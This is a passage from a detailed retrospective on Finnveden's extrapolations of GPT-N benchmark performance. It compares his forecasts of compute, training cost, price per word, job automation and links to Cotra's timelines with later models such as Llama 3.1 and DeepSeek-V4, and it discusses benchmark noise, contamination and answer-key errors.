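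The same contrast appears in larger data sets. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises a study by David Owen, whose method closely resembles Finnveden's. Owen used scaling laws to estimate the loss of 36 models, which came from 11 architectures and spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. He then fitted sigmoids to the weaker models' scores on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks), and checked the curves against the stronger models' scores.

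When he predicted one order of magnitude ahead, his forecasts of aggregate scores were off by 6 percentage points on average. His forecasts for individual tasks were more erratic: over half had less than 10% error, but some were much further off, particularly for multiple-choice tasks. Forecasts were also inaccurate when the only data came from models that had barely begun to improve.

PaLM used about 0.9 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and on Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 used about 0.9 more than PaLM. Finnveden's results are therefore roughly what you would expect from Owen's. Longer forecasts are riskier. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that its forecasts from compute were useful as long as the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. Beyond that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became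 unreliable. The 90% mark at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was about 2.3 orders of magnitude beyond PaLM.

Alyssa Vance was much more pessimistic about predicting progress on individual tasks in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022). She tested whether large gains on a task from a small to a medium model were followed by large gains from the medium to a large one. Across PaLM's three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), the earlier gain explained only 4% of the variation in the later gain (R² = 0.04). She also found essentially no correlation for DeepMind's Gopher models, or for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

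Branwen replied that the comparison was too noisy to reveal a pattern. Each task has a limited number of questions, and retraining the same model with a different random seed would change its scores. Percentages also squash differences near 0 and 100. He argued that dozens of tasks run on the same few models amount to a single comparison, and that models one order of magnitude apart are too close to show much.

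Vance answered that pure noise should make the correlation negative. The medium model's score enters both gains, with opposite signs, so a lucky result raises the first gain and lowers the second. She simulated this with 60 imaginary tasks and found that heavy noise usually gave a negative correlation. She also reran the Gopher analysis on a logit scale, which stretches differences near the extremes, and the correlation was still zero.

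Her answer rules out noise as the whole explanation, but noise could still be part of it. If some tasks improve faster than others, that would raise the correlation, and noise could lower it by roughly the same amount. Another commenter showed that steep S-curves could have the same effect. If a task goes from failure to mastery between two models, a large gain in one step doesn't help predict the gain in the next. The choice of scale also matters. A reader who measured gains by the reduction in log-error found a closer relationship in the Gopher data.

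Vance's result is a good reason to distrust a forecast for one task based on its latest gain. It is a much weaker reason to distrust Finnveden's average, which draws on eight models and many tasks and doesn't require the same tasks to improve quickly at each step.

### Comparing models from different generations

Even with a correct compute estimate, old and new models would not be fully comparable, because developers learn what the tests look like. A developer might add question-and-answer material to the training text, or choose the training mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this in 56 base models and distinguishes it from cheating with leaked answers.

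At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, and the gap nearly vanished. They also recreated the gap by giving the extra training to only some of the older models. Both results support their view that the newer models did better mostly because they had had more practice at that kind of test.

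The format of the questions also matters. On ARC and HellaSwag, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no real advantage for newer models when the tester compared the probabilities a model gave each possible answer. When the tester labeled the answers with letters and asked the model to choose one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.

Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities it gave to each answer, while OpenAI asked GPT-4 for the letter of the right answer. This makes the ARC result hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 is 34 points ahead of GPT-3 on ARC but only 4 points ahead on Winogrande, and some of that difference may come from the change in format. The study did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it cannot show whether this happened. OpenAI does acknowledge that it trained GPT-4 on part of the training set for GSM8K, one of the benchmarks it tested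 the model on, but Finnveden did not use that benchmark.

More recent work suggests that the problem varies by subject. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to the best scores that developers reach with a given amount of compute, after fine-tuning and other later training. They then checked the curves from one period against the next period's models. The curves held up well on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept beating them on difficult mathematics. Each of the later periods lasted only three months, and they checked the curves only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The results therefore show the effect of time at a given scale, but not how well a sigmoid extends to larger models.

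### Capability scores in place of loss

Finnveden's method needs a loss, or at least enough information to estimate one, and companies now rarely publish either for their leading models. Since 2024, several forecasters have replaced the loss with a general capability score calculated from benchmark results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) took 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks and calculated the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family of similar models, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more capability from their compute than others. Ruan and colleagues could then place GPT-4 on the scale without knowing its compute, and they used weaker models' results to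 accurately predict its performance on tasks that require a series of actions.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with compute as predictors of benchmark results across 38 models. It fitted curves to earlier models and used them to predict later models' results. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with a capability score and 10.2 with compute. A forecast of future models also has to predict the capability score from something known in advance. Extrapolating it from release dates worked best, with a typical error of 8.2 points for the leading models, compared with 11.9 when predicting benchmark scores directly from compute.

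A version by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers also copes with models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together, using a sigmoid:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because easy and hard benchmarks overlap, the scale can continue after models reach the top of the older benchmarks. Finnveden's fixed set of tests could not be extended this way.

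This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated measure of AI progress. But the numbers have no natural meaning, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture differences between models, such as a model that is unusually good at programming but weak at interpreting images. Because the score comes from benchmarks, it does not show how much compute a future model will need. To predict that, a forecaster still has to relate capability to compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no fall to fiftyfold.

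## Were the forecasts about compute, cost and useful work right?

Finnveden used his curves to estimate how much compute near-optimal performance would take, what the training run and each word of output would cost, and which jobs such a model could do. By near-optimal he meant scores close to the assumed maximum on nearly all the benchmarks.

### How much compute?

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden estimated that near-optimal performance would need at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. He would have been somewhat surprised if two orders of magnitude had been enough, and he thought five or six would more likely than not be enough.

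Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of the hundredfold case because its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give it about 121 times GPT-3's compute. The table compares it with GPT-3 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models use only part of the network for each token, so the compute estimates count only the active parameters, 37 billion for V3 and 49 billion for V4-Pro. The newer scores come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for which DeepSeek also tested Llama, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All four are base models, before any fine-tuning.

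| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Multiple of GPT-3 | 1 | 121 | 10 | 31 |
| HellaSwag, % | 79.3 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| HellaSwag, normalised | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Winogrande, % | 77.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| Winogrande, normalised | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| DROP, F1 | 36.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
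| TriviaQA, % | 71.2 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 85.6 |

DeepSeek gave V4-Pro no worked examples on HellaSwag and Winogrande, so its slightly lower scores there mean little.

Finnveden was right that a hundredfold increase would not be enough. Llama's scores of 0.86 and 0.72 are well short of the maximum, even though Meta could draw on four more years of research on training methods.

His allowance for better software is harder to judge. He took about one order of magnitude off his estimate, after weighing software improvements against possible bottlenecks such as data. DeepSeek-V3 came out more than two years after PaLM and used slightly more compute. It beat PaLM by 18 points on DROP, though it was given three worked examples and PaLM was given one. It scored no higher than PaLM on Winogrande, so no single adjustment for software fits both results.

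The forecast of five or six orders of magnitude is still open, because no known training run has used that much more compute than GPT-3. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Developers may well have done larger runs without disclosing them. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would pass five orders of magnitude in 2027 and six around the start of 2029.

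Grok 4's estimated compute is also the amount at which Finnveden's revised 2023 axis put an average score of 90%. The model's scores on the old benchmarks would test that forecast, but xAI did not publish them, and its announcement concentrated on harder benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cannot be used to test it either, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from benchmark scores.

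Finnveden did better on data. He counted a little over a trillion tokens in Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, and thought developers could get at least ten times more if they had the money. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

### The old benchmarks and their real maximum

Nobody can now recalculate Finnveden's average for a leading model. The base-model tables for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 leave out six of his eleven categories: the SAT analogies, the word scrambles, OpenAI's arithmetic problems, ANLI, GPT-3's translation tests and the full SuperGLUE suite. HellaSwag, Winogrande, TriviaQA and DROP have stayed in use longest. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) still uses the first three, along with PIQA, OpenBookQA and the reading test RACE.

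Even when a benchmark is still in use, its scores may not be comparable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 49.2% on OpenBookQA for the 405-billion-parameter model, while GPT-3 scored 65.4%. Llama is far better at almost everything else, so its lower score almost certainly comes from a different way of scoring the answers.

Errors in the benchmarks limit how high any model can score. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. Gemini marked 1.1% as having the wrong answer labelled as best and 8.0% as having several correct answers. If a perfect reader were marked wrong on every mislabelled question and half of the ambiguous ones, it would score about 95%. Finnveden assumed a maximum of 100%. Using 95% instead raises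 Llama's normalised score from 0.86 to 0.92 and leaves GPT-4, which scored 95.3%, no room to improve.

DROP probably has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong in samples from fifteen benchmarks. In the three reading benchmarks, including DROP, they threw out between 41 and 86 of every 250 questions, mostly because the answer key could not list every acceptable answer. DeepSeek's results are consistent with such a limit. V4-Pro used about four times the compute of its smaller sibling V4-Flash and scored 62.6 against 33.9 on a test of factual recall, but 88.7 against 88.6 on DROP. A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.6 on DROP, so the limit is at least that high.

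The pronoun tests seem to have fewer faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues rejected only 5 of 200 questions from the original Winograd set. Most of the models they tested in January 2025 still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. The shortfall on Winogrande may therefore be a real weakness, though Winogrande is a different and much larger set.

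If a benchmark's true maximum score is lower than Finnveden assumed, models were closer to it than his graphs showed, and his compute estimates for that benchmark were too high.

Overlap with training data has the opposite effect. Meta's team found text similar to 85% of the HellaSwag questions in Llama's training data and estimated that this added 14 points to the score. Some of those points may have another cause, because about two thirds of the questions come from the how-to site WikiHow, and Chizhov and colleagues found those easier for every model. They may also be copied around the web most often. On Winogrande, Meta found 6% overlap and no gain.

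### What did training cost?

Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, using three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 would cost about $1 billion, and using five to six orders more would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software, he lowered the second estimate to $10–100 billion. He expected cheaper hardware to reduce it to $1–10 billion over the next five to ten years.

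Hardware has become cheaper more slowly than that. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 time to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the typical rate of $2 an hour that Epoch AI uses, the run cost about $62 million, or 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. DeepSeek-V3's training run got nearly the same compute per dollar. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that it took 2.788 million hours on a related chip, or about $5.5 million. A dollar therefore bought about 2.5 times as much compute in 2024 as Finnveden had assumed it did in 2020. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose hardware estimates he used, had guessed at a tenfold improvement every eight or nine years, which is close to this pace, while Finnveden thought improvement might be faster.

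At 2024 prices, a training run with five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 would cost roughly $50–500 billion, and nobody is known to have spent close to that on one run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, about ten times the figure for GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, based on Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price.

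The strongest models of 2026 would probably come close to the real maximum on nearly all the old benchmarks, although the published scores cannot confirm it. If they do, the final training run cost about the bottom of Finnveden's range or less. His estimate of $100 billion to $1 trillion was far too high for what developers would have to pay, mainly because he was pricing a naive scale-up of GPT-3, which developers did not do.

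Epoch AI finds that the final training run is also only a small fraction of what developers spend on compute for research and development. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of running models for customers.

### The price of a word

Finnveden marked the point on his graph where reading or writing one word would cost one cent. He compared this with paying someone $10 an hour to handle 15 words a minute, and thought that price could seriously limit the use of a model that was still worse than people at every task. He expected near-optimal models to cost less than this if better hardware and algorithms cut running costs at least tenfold.

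At the time, GPT-3 cost one cent per 250 tokens, or $40 per million. At 1.4 tokens per word, one cent per word is about $7,100 per million tokens, nearly 180 times as much. Finnveden assumed that price rises in proportion to model size, so a model would reach one cent per word at about 31 trillion parameters.

Prices never came near the threshold. GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive when OpenAI released it in February 2025, at $150 per million output tokens. The following month OpenAI charged $600 for o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before answering, and even that was less than a tenth of the threshold.

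The forecast was right, but mainly because models improved without using more parameters for each token, and Finnveden did not build that into it. He expected better models to be much larger and therefore much more expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters for each token, fewer than a third of GPT-3's 175 billion. Small models have improved too. *Think Twice* (2026) tested open base models on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The best scores were 81% on HellaSwag and 70% on TriviaQA, both about GPT-3's level, and 72 on DROP, about twice GPT-3's score.

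Cost per word has also become a less useful measure, because models now produce a lot of text that the customer never reads. If a model reasons for 20,000 tokens before writing a 200-word answer, the answer costs about 0.1 cents per word at $10 per million tokens. At $150 per million, it costs 1.5 cents per word, which is above Finnveden's line.

### Which jobs could it do?

Finnveden expected that people could quite easily adapt a near-optimal model to customer service and telemarketing, to personal assistance such as scheduling and routine email, and to research assistance, including finding papers, copy-editing and writing routine code. He thought putting this into practice could still take years. He did not think such a model could automate most human economic activity.

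In the comments, a researcher in natural language processing who posted as julianjm disputed the inference from benchmark scores to the ability to do jobs, arguing that a saturated benchmark mostly shows how far it was from the real goal. Models fine-tuned for SuperGLUE had already nearly matched the human score on it without transforming anything. The human score was itself low, because annotators working without context disagree about ambiguous questions, so matching it did not make a model reliable. Programs had also come to make fewer errors than the annotators on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, but still nobody could say that machines understood syntax.

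The commenter also thought that reliability, accountability and integration with existing software would decide whether businesses adopted a model. A customer service agent, for example, works through several badly designed computer systems while applying company policy. Someone would have to turn those systems and policies into a form that a model could use, and after that an ordinary web page might serve the customer just as well.

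Finnveden replied that many tasks tolerate errors. He considered an error rate between 0.1% and 1% acceptable for cheap orders, and said a person could check an important email before it goes out. He guessed that 90% on these deliberately difficult benchmarks would mean at least 99% in ordinary use, but julianjm rejected this. Finnveden also repeated his argument that a model shown only a few examples has little room to exploit a benchmark's quirks. But he conceded that even GPT-3 with six more orders of magnitude of compute could not do jobs such as management, accounting or programming as competently as a person.

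Chizhov and colleagues' audit of HellaSwag supports julianjm's view of what benchmarks measure. They removed the opening of each story and left only the four endings. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model still chose the right ending 62% of the time, compared with 84% when it could read the story. About 85% of the questions had at least one absurd wrong answer. Finnveden's argument about few examples does not address this problem, because a model needs no examples to prefer a sensible sentence to a garbled one.

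Later results on programming support this. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's team tested the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0% and Llama 24.5%, although the two base models score almost the same on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Fine-tuning may explain some of the gap, but nobody could have predicted the gap from those two benchmarks.

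Today's systems are not a direct test of what a scaled-up GPT-3 could do, because developers now do much more than train a model to predict text. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialists from its V4 base models, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what scores well. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. That model can reason at length before answering and call outside tools in a standard format. Finnveden's remark about programming could therefore be true of a GPT-3 trained with a million times as much compute, yet be a poor guide to the systems people use. He correctly expected developers to adapt models through fine-tuning, perhaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback. He also thought that once a model handled language well, connecting it to other software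 would take less than a year of engineering.

### The link to Cotra's timelines report

Finnveden also compared his result with a 2020 draft report by Cotra, his future colleague at Open Philanthropy, on when AI might transform society. Her central model starts from the computing power of the human brain to estimate how many parameters a neural network would need to match a person at a task. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs. The compute for each sample depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. For GPT-3, the horizon length is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For learning a new skill, it might be 100,000 times as long.

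In this model, a longer horizon makes training more expensive but does not change the number of parameters. Evidence from short tasks about how many parameters are needed would therefore apply to long tasks too. Five to six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 corresponds to roughly 100 to 500 trillion parameters by the formula Finnveden used. The brain has about 200 trillion synapses, and Cotra's median was close to that range.

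Finnveden called this only some evidence that her median was roughly right. Her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters, so agreement was not very surprising. The benchmarks cover a small part of what people can do in a short time, and only in language. Some other method might reach human level with a much smaller model than scaling up GPT would require. He was also not sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

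The two estimates later stopped agreeing. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden explained that the Chinchilla laws move them in opposite directions, because a given benchmark score takes less compute to reach, while a brain-sized model needs more data and therefore more compute to train. When he put the new laws into his copy of Cotra's model, the median compute estimate rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. On the axis he used in 2023, an average score of 90% needed only about a trillion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the brain has synapses.

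Cotra also changed her forecast in August 2022, moving her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough.
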